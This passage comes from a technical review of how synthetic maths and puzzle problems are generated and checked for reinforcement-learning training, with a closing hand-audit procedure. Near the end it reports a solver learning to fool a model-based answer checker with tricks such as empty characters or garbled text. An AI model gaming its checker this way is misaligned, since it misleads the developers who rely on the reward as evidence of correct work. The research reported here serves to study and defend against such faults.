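Lample and Charton's remedy was to derive new integrals from ones already in the set, using integration by parts. If the set already contains the integral of −cos x, which is −sin x, the rule gives

$$\int x \sin x\,dx = -x\cos x - \int(-\cos x)\,dx = -x\cos x + \sin x.$$

The bias affects what a model learns. According to *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023), a model that Lample and Charton trained only on integrals from algebra software solved 17.2% of those made by differentiation, and a model trained on the second set had similar trouble with the first. Every answer in both sets was correct, but the models had learned to handle one shape of problem rather than integration in general.

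### Logic puzzles with one solution

In a zebra puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house in a row. Bruun and Smart (2025) generate such puzzles in *MultiZebraLogic* by drawing a random solution and adding true clues until no other solution fits. Suppose the solution has a nurse with a cat in house 1, a baker with a fish in house 2 and a teacher with a dog in house 3. There are six ways to place the jobs and six ways to place the pets, so 36 arrangements are possible before any clues are added.

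| Clue added | Arrangements left |
|---|---|
| The baker does not live in house 1 | 24 |
| The nurse lives directly to the left of the baker | 12 |
| The teacher keeps the dog | 4 |
| The dog lives in house 3 | 2 |
| The nurse keeps the cat | 1 |

Each time the generator adds a clue, a program called a *constraint solver* finds and counts every arrangement that fits the clues so far. The generator discards the clue if the count doesn't change. Once only one arrangement remains, the generator tries deleting each clue in turn and puts it back if a second solution appears. In this puzzle it can delete the clue about the baker and house 1, because the next clue already rules that house out, but it has to keep the other four.

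*ZebraLogic* (2025) works in the opposite direction, starting with every true clue and removing clues at random as long as a solver confirms that the solution is still unique. Either way, the program proves that the puzzle has exactly one answer. SAND-Math's test, which checks whether two attempts by a model agree, can't prove that.

The solver doesn't guarantee that the puzzle is hard for a language model. Bruun and Smart control difficulty by changing the size of the grid and adding irrelevant clues, such as one about a resident who knows that snails are molluscs. In a version of the puzzles about Danish open sandwiches, with four objects and five attributes for each, adding five irrelevant clues lowered the accuracy of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, by 15 percentage points (standard error 7). Both projects built their puzzles mainly to test models, but the same generators could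 supply training data.

A puzzle doesn't need a unique solution if a program can check answers directly against the rules. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) makes Sudoku problems by blanking out cells in a completed grid. Its marking program accepts any grid that obeys the rules, so it needs neither a stored solution nor a program that can solve Sudoku.

### Turning a word problem around

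Word problems are harder to build from the answer because somebody has to write the story. MetaMath reuses the story of an existing problem and reverses the question. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. The reversed version states that she earns $18 and asks how many eggs the ducks lay. The answer must be the hidden number, since 18/2 + 3 + 4 = 16.

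Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, a different team from PromptCoT's, added a check on the result. Their software picks a number in the problem at random and hides it. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, then rewrites the problem so that it states the old answer and asks for the hidden number. The same model, given only the new problem, tries to solve it and returns one of three results:

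- **An answer.** A program compares it with the hidden number and accepts the problem only if they match.
- **No unique answer.** The remainder when 17 is divided by 5 is 2, but "Which number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5?" has infinitely many answers.
- **A leak.** One seating problem concerned "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas". Hiding the 3 doesn't help if the names are still there to count.

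If the problem fails, the software tries again with another rewrite or another number. It eventually found an acceptable version for 96 of 100 GSM8K problems and 28 of 30 from the 2024 AIME.

If the old answer was right and the rewrite is faithful, the hidden number always satisfies the new problem. A model judges whether any other number does too, so the guarantee is weaker than for a zebra puzzle. The check also limits difficulty, because it discards sound problems that Gemini-3-Flash can't solve along with the broken ones.

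Reversing a problem doesn't reliably make it harder. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model fell from 56.8% on the original 2024 AIME problems to 37.5% on the reversed ones, but Llama 3.1 70B rose from 1.1% to 23.2% on the 2025 problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that low starting scores and small tests explain such jumps. But Llama's rise, from about 3 correct attempts to 65 out of 280, seems too large for chance. Some of the hidden numbers may have been easy to guess. In a small share of cases, a model gave the answer to the original problem, which suggests that it had memorised the original.

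To test the reversed problems as training data, the researchers added either reversed versions or duplicates to a set of 1,000 GSM8K problems. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on each set using GRPO and tested them on six benchmarks. Training with reversed problems gave the best score, or tied for it, in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.6% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, before training, 46.2% after training with duplicates and 48.5% after training with reversed problems. Llama 3.1 8B did better with duplicates, scoring 32.8% against 30.9% with reversed problems.

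These differences are small, and they are harder to trust because the researchers reported each model's results on a benchmark using the saved version that scored best on that same benchmark. This favours both trained models over the untrained one and adds noise to the comparison between the two trained models. All four models improved on the 2024 AIME, but the best scored only 3.6%.

### Generators with adjustable difficulty

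A program that generates random grids or functions can produce as many problems as a developer wants, whereas reversing an existing problem yields at most a few. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 100 such generators, each with its own checker, in areas such as algebra, graphs, logic and games. Each generator has settings that control difficulty, such as the degree of a polynomial or the number of points in a graph.

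These settings let a developer raise the difficulty as the model improves. In one experiment, a model learned to spell words backwards. It started with three-letter words, and the words became longer whenever its success rate passed 70%. It learned faster and became more accurate than a model that practised on all lengths from the start.

Spelling backwards is of little use in itself, so what matters is whether practice on such tasks carries over to ordinary maths. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on the library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks:

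| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Only the last gain is clearly larger than the statistical error. Because the tasks were the same for both models, much of the effect must depend on the model.

Zeng and colleagues went further with RLVE, a set of 400 generators they wrote by hand. Many are adapted from programming contests, but the model has to work out the output without running code. Every generator has a difficulty level that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. When the model gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level, the software adds the next level and drops the lowest ones to keep the range narrow. If the range covers four levels, a model that has reached level 9 practises on levels 6 to 9.

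Adjustable difficulty suits GRPO, which gets no signal from a group of rollouts that are all correct or all incorrect. With a low fixed ceiling on difficulty, the model eventually solved every problem and stopped learning, while with a high fixed ceiling, most problems were too hard or too easy to be useful. The adjustable ceiling kept the share of useful problems highest.

To test whether variety matters more than volume, Zeng and colleagues also trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators for the same amount of training, then tested them on 50 other generators. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of generators. A single generator can supply endless new problems, but they all call for much the same reasoning, so a model soon has little left to learn from them.

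One 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped improving from training on its original set of about 136,000 problems. Training with RLVE then raised its average score on six ordinary maths, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.4 points, while continued training on the original set added only 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computing. This is encouraging, but the comparison favours RLVE because the model had already learned most of what it could from the original set.

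A comparison with DeepMath-103K, a set of hard maths problems, is fairer. Starting from another model of the same size, RLVE scored about two points higher on average. The two were roughly level on the AIME, and RLVE did better on two other maths tests and on coding and logic. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepMath-103K cost about $138,000 to build, although writing RLVE's 400 generators by hand also took a lot of work.

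Connecting the tasks in a fixed collection produces more problems. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, join two tasks whenever the output of one has the right form to be the input of the other. For example, a solver might have to put the letters of "lion" in alphabetical order, giving "ilno", and then move each letter one place along the alphabet, giving "jmop". A program carries out each step, so it can also compute the answer to the whole chain. The reward is the share of the chain's steps that the solver gets right before its first mistake, so a solver that is wrong only at step 3 of a four-step chain earns 0.5.

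With 300 base tasks and the same amount of training, the combined problems improved contest maths scores by one or two points more than the separate tasks did. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME average rose from 58.5% to 61.7% with the combined problems and to 59.8% with the separate tasks. Qwen3-14B's average rose from 74.8% to 77.0% with the combined problems and to 76.0% with the separate tasks.

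### Letting a model write the generator

Writing generators by hand limits how many kinds of task a set can contain. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the generators instead. The model writes small programs, which the researchers call *environments*. Each has one part that draws random values at a chosen difficulty, one that turns them into a question, and one that checks an answer.

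One of their environments asks for the cheapest path through a grid, moving only right or down and adding up the numbers on the way:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives a total of 25. The best path runs down the left side and along the bottom, for a total of 24. The checker finds this path by computing the lowest total for reaching each cell in turn, which is easy for a program. A model can write that program correctly even if it would often make mistakes working through the same laborious steps in words.

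The pipeline runs as follows:

1. The researchers collect about 100 keywords, such as "truth table" and "shortest paths". Some come from showing a model problems from existing benchmarks, and the researchers add others by hand.
2. The model writes eight environments for each keyword.
3. It then reviews the code and sample questions. An environment passes if its checker needs no stored answer, or if the task is much easier for a program than by hand. The questions must also be clear and free of shortcuts. The model gets one chance to revise a failed environment.
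4. Each surviving program generates problems at five levels of difficulty.
5. The model attempts the problems, and the researchers drop any environment where its success rate doesn't fall clearly as the level rises.

About half of the environments, 418 in all, passed the filters, and they supplied 16,000 training problems. The last filter catches many broken environments without anyone reading the code, because a checker that rejects every answer gives a success rate of zero at every level and one that accepts every answer gives 100%.

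He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the problems and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 kinds of reasoning task, and BBEH, its harder successor:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BBEH | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The relative gain on BBEH is 27%, but always giving the most common answer for each kind of task would score 13.1%. The BBH gain shrinks to 2.8 points when both models' prompts include three worked examples. Neither benchmark is fully independent of the training topics, because some of the keywords came from BBH and BBEH tests the same skills. The results on GSM8K and the AIME are stronger evidence of transfer, because the researchers included no problems from either kind of test.

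To see what the checkers contributed, He and colleagues also trained the model separately on answers that Claude worked out in words and on answers that it computed by writing and running code. The model scored 68.8% on BBH with the answers worked out in words, 74.9% with the computed answers and 75.2% with the full checkers. On BBEH, all three scores were within half a point of each other. Most of the benefit on BBH therefore came from using code, and it made little difference whether the code computed an answer or checked one.

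Using a wider variety of environments helped here too, though less consistently than for RLVE. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, 400 environments gave a score of 75.2% on BBH, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25.

A checker written by a model can contain an error, which then affects every problem its environment produces. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading models write environments for RLVE but gave up because the questions were ambiguous, the generators were unreliable, and the checkers were too sensitive to how a solver wrote its answer. The published code for the grid problem has a minor version of this last fault. It accepts 24 between the answer tags but not 24.0, or 24 with a space before it, so a model trained on it would lose rewards for correct answers because of their formatting.

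The best measurements of such faults come from tasks for AI agents. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks in which an agent uses software tools or changes code. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of good ones. Those written by the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of good solutions. Maths answers are usually simpler to check than an agent's actions, so checkers for sets like ReSyn probably make fewer such errors.

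In the records that Yin and colleagues examined closely, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. In GRPO training, such a checker mostly wastes computing time, because every rollout gets the same reward. A checker that accepts only one of several valid solutions does more damage, because it penalises correct work. The models often missed this fault because they tested their checkers only on solutions that made the same mistaken assumption.

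Human-written checkers can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the existing checkers. In 35 of those tasks, the software counted skipped tests as passes.

### Formal mathematics

All of these methods need an answer that a program can recognise, which excludes most proofs. Formal mathematics makes proofs checkable too. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model writes both a statement and its proof, and a program checks every step. A solver earns its reward when Lean accepts the proof, so the problem doesn't need a reference answer.

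A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on its own successful attempts to prove or disprove them. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each of the three, it also generated variants of the problem and trained on them until it could prove the original. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-weight prover from 2025, similarly trains on synthetic theorems of increasing difficulty, and it uses Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs.

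New statements can also come from old ones. *Synthetic Proofs with Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Obozov, Diskin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a statement with a known proof and uses Lean's tools to move step by step to related statements. It also turns solved problems into variants. For example, substituting u = a² and v = b² into the inequality u + v ≥ 2√(uv) gives a² + b² ≥ 2ab for positive a and b. Adding the condition a + b = 1 then leads to a² + b² ≥ 1/2.

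However, their system provides much less certainty than Lean. The models write proofs in ordinary language, and a program tests each new statement on random numbers. A false statement can pass this test. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but equals 41² at n = 40. Training on 30,000 generated problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the miniF2F benchmark from 47% to 53%, but another language model graded the answers.

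Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended problem. For example, a problem might say, "Positive numbers a, b and c add up to 1. Prove that abc is at most 1/27." If the translator declares a, b and c as whole numbers, no such numbers exist, because three positive whole numbers add up to at least 3. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof that abc is at most 1/27 and also a proof that abc is more than 1,000.

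Other errors come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. A statement that a difference of natural numbers is at least zero is therefore always true, whatever the original problem was about.

A developer can catch some faulty translations by running a prover to look for a contradiction in the formal statement's assumptions, and discarding the statement if it finds one. This doesn't catch a translation whose assumptions are consistent but which states a different theorem. That error does limited harm in training, since the model can still learn from a correct proof of the different theorem. Trivial statements are worse, because they reward the model for one-line proofs and inflate its apparent success rate.

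Whether the formal statement matches the original problem matters much more when the aim is to settle a particular question. In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The work this takes varies. The formal statement of one of the most important results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library, so a mathematician can compare it with the original quickly.

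## Checking that a problem makes sense and its answer is right

A constraint solver can prove that a logic puzzle has one solution, but most synthetic maths problems are ordinary text with an answer that a model worked out. Such an entry can have three different faults:

| Fault | Problem | Reference answer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is not well-posed | A rectangle has perimeter 20. What is its area? | 25 | A 5 × 5 rectangle fits, but so does a 4 × 6 rectangle with area 24 |
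| The reference answer is wrong | How many diagonals does a hexagon have? | 15 | The 15 includes the six sides, and the right answer is 9 |
| The marking program rejects a correct answer | What is the chance that a fair coin lands heads? | 1/2 | The solver writes 0.5, and the program compares only the characters |

A capable solver appears to fail in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, voting among many attempts can't determine the rectangle's area, and better marking software doesn't help with the hexagon problem.

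### Whether the problem has an answer

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents MathQ-Verify, a filter that uses a language model to check each problem in five steps and keeps only the problems that pass all five.

1. The text must be a maths problem and nothing else. A leftover instruction such as "please rewrite" fails, and so does a question that gives away its own answer.
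2. The language must be clean, without spelling mistakes, bad grammar or broken formulas.
3. The model splits the problem into its smallest separate conditions and checks each one against the rules of its field. A shape with a negative area fails.
4. The conditions must be able to hold together. "x is an even whole number" and "x = 2k + 1 for some whole number k" are each acceptable, but no x satisfies both.
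5. The conditions must be enough to reach the answer. A question about the sum of a polygon's interior angles fails if it doesn't give the number of sides.

The researchers built a test set, ValiMath, to measure how well the filter works. Five models wrote its problems from existing ones, and at least two maths experts labelled each problem. The set has 1,299 sound problems and 848 faulty ones, and the most common fault is a contradiction, with 300 cases. *Precision* here is the share of accepted problems that are sound, and *recall* is the share of sound problems that the filter accepts.

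| Rule for accepting a problem | Precision | Recall | Faulty problems accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 accepts it | 86.7% | 68.9% | 137 |
| At least one of three models accepts it | 78.4% | 87.0% | 311 |
| Three models all accept it | 91.4% | 61.5% | 75 |
| Five models all accept it | 92.4% | 50.8% | 54 |

The five steps improve precision. Simply asking DeepSeek-R1 whether each problem was correct gave a lower precision, 78.0%, at about the same recall. Adding more models helps less and less. Going from three to five rejects another tenth of the sound problems but only 21 more faulty ones.

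These precision figures also depend on the share of problems that are sound. The three-model rule accepts 61.5% of sound problems and 8.8% of faulty ones. If only 300 of 1,000 new problems were sound, it would accept about 185 sound problems and 62 faulty ones, for a precision of 75%. A developer therefore can't assume the 91.4% precision will hold for a different setter.

In a test with o4-mini, leaving out the language step reduced precision the most, from 80.9% to 74.5%. Leaving out the contradiction or completeness step reduced it by two points or less. Language errors make up only 14% of the faulty problems in ValiMath, so the language step probably catches other faults too.

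Every step relies on a model's judgment, including the check for contradictions. The earlier problem about the largest cross-section of a cube has no maximum, but a model that answers that a regular hexagon has the largest perimeter would not flag anything as missing.

### Contradictions planted on purpose

Another way to test a checker is to give it deliberately broken problems. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, built a set called UnsolvableQA for this purpose. For maths, they start with an AIME problem that a DeepSeek reasoning model can solve. The model then plans a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a solution step so that it breaks a basic rule of mathematics. A model rewrites the problem to fit this plan, in the style of the original.

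DeepSeek-R1 then looks for the contradiction. If it finds none, the researchers show it the plan and it tries again. They keep only problems it classifies as unsolvable, and they check the final test set by hand. For puzzles, they can use ordinary programs. To make an unsolvable maze, for example, software blocks a junction that every route passes through, then searches the maze to confirm that no route remains.

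One of their maths problems asks for the greatest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. That number is 5694, since 1694, 5194, 5614 and 5691 are all multiples of 7. The problem then defines Q and R as the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000, and asks for Q + R. It also requires N and Q + R to leave the same remainder on division by 7. This condition fails, because 5694 leaves 3 and 5 + 694 = 699 leaves 6. A solver that ignores the condition will still answer 699.

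Models that are good at solving problems often miss such conflicts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the ordinary AIME problems in the test but flagged only 21% of the 47 contradictory ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 40%, and GPT-5.1 at a low reasoning setting flagged 43%.

If a problem like this enters a training set with 699 as its reference answer, GRPO rewards rollouts that ignore the conflict and penalises those that point it out. We expect this to teach a model to invent answers, but direct evidence is lacking. Peng and colleagues trained on unsolvable problems, but labelled them correctly as "unsolvable" rather than giving them made-up answers.

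Their experiments show that training only on solvable problems can make a model either worse or better at recognising unsolvable ones. The share of unsolvable problems recognised fell from 34.6% to 4.1% for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 38.8% to 62.6% for Qwen3-4B. When the researchers added labelled unsolvable problems and a penalty for wrongly calling a problem unsolvable, Qwen3-4B reached 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable problems also rose. When they used the penalty without the unsolvable problems, the smallest Qwen model almost stopped calling anything unsolvable.

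### Voting on the answer

Once a problem passes these checks, it still needs a correct reference answer. The cheapest method is to have a model solve it several times and store the most frequent answer. Suppose each attempt is right 70% of the time, the attempts are independent, and every wrong attempt gives the same wrong answer. Three attempts produce the right label if at least two of them are right:

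$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

For any odd number n of attempts that are each right with probability p, the chance is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which is 90% for nine attempts. Voting does better still if the wrong answers differ from one another. Three right attempts out of nine can then win, provided that no wrong answer appears more than twice.

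Majority voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to become the label, whether or not it is correct. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the label is right 35% of the time with three attempts and 27% with nine. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this pattern for small models on hard science questions.

The calculation also assumes that the model has a 70% chance on every problem. An average of 70% can hide something quite different. Suppose instead that on one problem in five the model always makes the same mistake, such as forgetting the empty set in the SAND-Math example. On the rest, it is right 87.5% of the time. A single attempt is still right 0.8 × 87.5% = 70% of the time, but voting now has a ceiling:

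| Attempts | Label right, no shared mistake | Label right, shared mistake on 20% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.0% |

Requiring all nine attempts to agree makes this worse. They all give the right answer for 0.8 × 0.875⁹ = 24% of problems and the same wrong answer for the full 20%. So about 45% of the unanimous labels are wrong, even though full agreement makes them look as reliable as possible.

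*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how often real models repeat a mistake. Qwen3 models attempted each problem eight times, with their reasoning mode on and off. The measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If six attempts are wrong, and four of them give 12 while two give 15, the chance is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 0.47. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average on MATH-500 was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. On AIME problems it was 0.26 with reasoning and 0.14 without. Reasoning raised the average in all ten such comparisons.

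This matters because developers generally use reasoning models to produce reference answers. But reasoning also reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14%. In Althoubi's tests the two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting was about as useful as before, relative to the room left for improvement. Giving more weight to attempts in which the model seemed confident didn't help, as none of 280 combinations of method, model and test beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

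Labels are least reliable on hard problems. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of problems with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. A partial remedy in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) is to accept a label only if the leading answer has a large share of the votes and a clear lead over the next. This removes weakly supported labels, which GRPO would otherwise reinforce most strongly because matching rollouts get a larger advantage when there are fewer of them. A threshold on votes doesn't catch a mistake that every attempt makes.

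### Asking different models

Models from different companies should share fewer mistakes than repeated attempts by one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this by having Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve every problem once. On MATH-500, all four gave the same answer to 85% of problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On the 2024 AIME, the most common answer among the four was right for 21 of 30 problems, compared with 13 for the most common answer among 32 attempts by Qwen3-235B.

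The errors were less correlated across companies, but far from independent. The average correlation was 0.68 between attempts by one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Liu gives a formula for how often M models all reach the same wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

Here, a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the chance that all M models are wrong.

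Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of problems. With the measured correlations, this formula gives about 11% for a correlation of 0.47 and about 18% for 0.68. If half of all wrong answers are the tempting one, s⁴ is 1/16, and four models from different families would agree on a wrong answer for about 11% × 1/16 = 0.7% of problems.

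The measured rates vary with the subject. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 4% of OlympiadBench problems and 3% of the graduate science questions in GPQA. The 3% for GPQA makes agreement look much more reliable than it was, because the four models seldom agreed on those questions, and when they did, they were right only 77% of the time. Some of these mistakes came from a shared habit, such as giving a result in the usual textbook unit when the question required another.

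Larger surveys mostly use multiple-choice tests, where models are more likely to give the same wrong answer by chance because there are few options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the rate was 60%, compared with 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so the errors of the best models may be less independent than a developer expects.

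More recent tests also find that models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models in pairs and reports that when both models in a pair got an image question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

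A developer can also measure which models differ most. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how alike 38 models are from how well software can compress their writing together, then compared the models' errors on ten other tests, including the AIME and GSM8K. On a scale where 0 means no more shared wrong answers than expected by chance, the pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.17 and the pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.09. Differences in the answers' meaning, which embeddings measure, did not predict independent errors in this way.

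Agreement among models can also help find wrong reference answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven multiple-choice questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of them, the stored answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such agreement is only a reason to review a question. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed six of 46 science questions, which could mean that the questions were flawed or that the models shared a misconception.

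### Running code and asking a judge

Running code provides evidence that doesn't come from another model's opinion. In Liao and colleagues' system, a model translates each attempted solution into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the attempt's final answer. If they match, the attempt gets extra votes. Suppose five attempts answer 15 and three answer 9, and the code confirms only two attempts, both answering 9. If a confirmed attempt counts as five votes, 9 wins by 11 votes to 5.

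The researchers trained small models on the test problems, using labels produced this way instead of the official answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 15.8% on the 2024 AIME with plain voting and 20.8% with the code check. The improvement was smaller on the easier MATH-500, from 73.0% to 74.6%. For logic puzzles, the same system can translate the conditions into input for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

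A program written to check a solution can repeat the solution's mistake. If the solution omits the empty set, a program translated from it probably omits it too. A safer program is written from the problem statement alone and tries every case when there are few enough. The SAND-Math problem has only 64 subsets to test. The model may still misread the statement, and many problems in geometry or analysis have no finite list of cases to try.

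The remaining option is to have a model read a solution and judge whether it is right, but a model is a poor judge of its own work. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and compared ways of choosing among them. At least one solution was right for 17 of the problems. Choosing by Qwen's own scores gave a right solution for 9 problems, a simple vote gave one for 11, and taking the most common answer among the four different models gave one for all 17.

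Using a different model as judge only partly removes the problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct, and it underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was sometimes especially large for models from the judge's own company.

Several judges together can be quite accurate if a developer is willing to discard most of the material. In *Theoria* (2026), three model-based judges each approved solutions to 57% of a set of hard exam questions, and 91% to 93% of the approved answers matched the key. All three approved solutions to only 36% of the questions, and 97% of those answers matched. The discarded questions probably include many of the hardest, which developers most want to keep.

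### Correct answers that the software rejects

Marking software usually finds the final answer in a solver's text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. Better programs use algebra software to recognise equal expressions, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs on answers to problems from four training sets. When a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time, but on average the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers, and only 78% on the difficult Skywork-OR1 set. They could fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or 3 hours with 180 minutes. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger solvers, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

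Trivial formatting differences also cause many failures. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning. Four marking programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For Math-Verify, a popular program, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in its default setting, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. Two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the pairs Xin tested.

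These figures show where the software fails but not how often it fails in training, because solvers don't produce the rewritten forms at the same rates. For real answers, *TinyV* (2025) finds that the main cause of wrongful rejection is words in the solver's answer or the reference answer.

Loosening the comparison can create the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. One program Xin tested allows numbers to differ by one part in 10,000, so it rejects 1,001 when the answer is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Marking should catch off-by-one mistakes in counting problems.

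Some problems have several right answers but the reference gives only one, so a correct answer can be rejected. For example, "Find a prime number p for which p + 2 is also prime" has the answers 3, 5, 11 and many more. Correct answers can also be rejected when they are lists or families of solutions. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the answer was ten whole numbers, and Math-Verify rejected a solver's response that gave all ten in two groups.

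Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, show how much this can distort a set of apparent failures. They examined answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that earlier researchers had labelled incorrect. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. They used GPT-5 Pro to look for other valid answers and found that the reference answer was incomplete for 9.0% of the problems. After also checking for equivalent forms, they removed 16.4% of the collection.

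The simplest fix is to write problems whose answers have only one form, such as the whole numbers in SAND-Math. AIME problems often say the answer is a fraction m/n in lowest terms and ask for m + n, so that 6/8 and 0.75 both give 3 + 4 = 7. "Find a prime" can become "find the smallest prime". This makes marking much more reliable, although some questions don't fit the format.

Another fix is to call a model only when the rules reject an answer. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this raised recall by about three points and kept precision above 98%. A 7-billion-parameter solver trained with the combined checker averaged 57.3% on six maths tests, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. But a solver can learn to exploit a model that checks its answers during training. When the researchers fine-tuned a small model to be a better checker, it accepted more correct answers in ordinary tests, but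 the solver then found patterns that made the checker accept wrong ones. Every checker that wrote out its reasoning was easy to fool with tricks such as empty characters or garbled text, more so than checkers that gave only a verdict.

### Auditing a sample by hand

Because models can share a mistake at every stage, somebody has to check a random sample without relying on them. A workable procedure is:

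1. Finish all the automatic filtering, including selection by difficulty, and then draw at least 100 problems at random. Do not replace the ones that look too hard to check.
2. Give each problem to a qualified reader without the reference answer. The reader first decides whether the conditions are consistent and sufficient, and then solves the problem. Code is fine for calculations, but the reader should write or check it against the problem statement.
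3. Compare the reader's answer with the reference. If they differ, a second reader works on the problem independently before the two discuss it. A second reader should also check some of the matches.
4. Run the marking program on the right answer in several forms, such as a fraction, a decimal and a version with a full stop. Try some near misses as well.
5. Record each fault under one of the three headings and count them separately. Mark a problem "unresolved" if the readers can't settle it, and don't count it as correct.
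6. Fix the cause of the faults, rerun the pipeline and draw a new sample. The old one no longer gives a fair estimate, because the fixes were designed around it.

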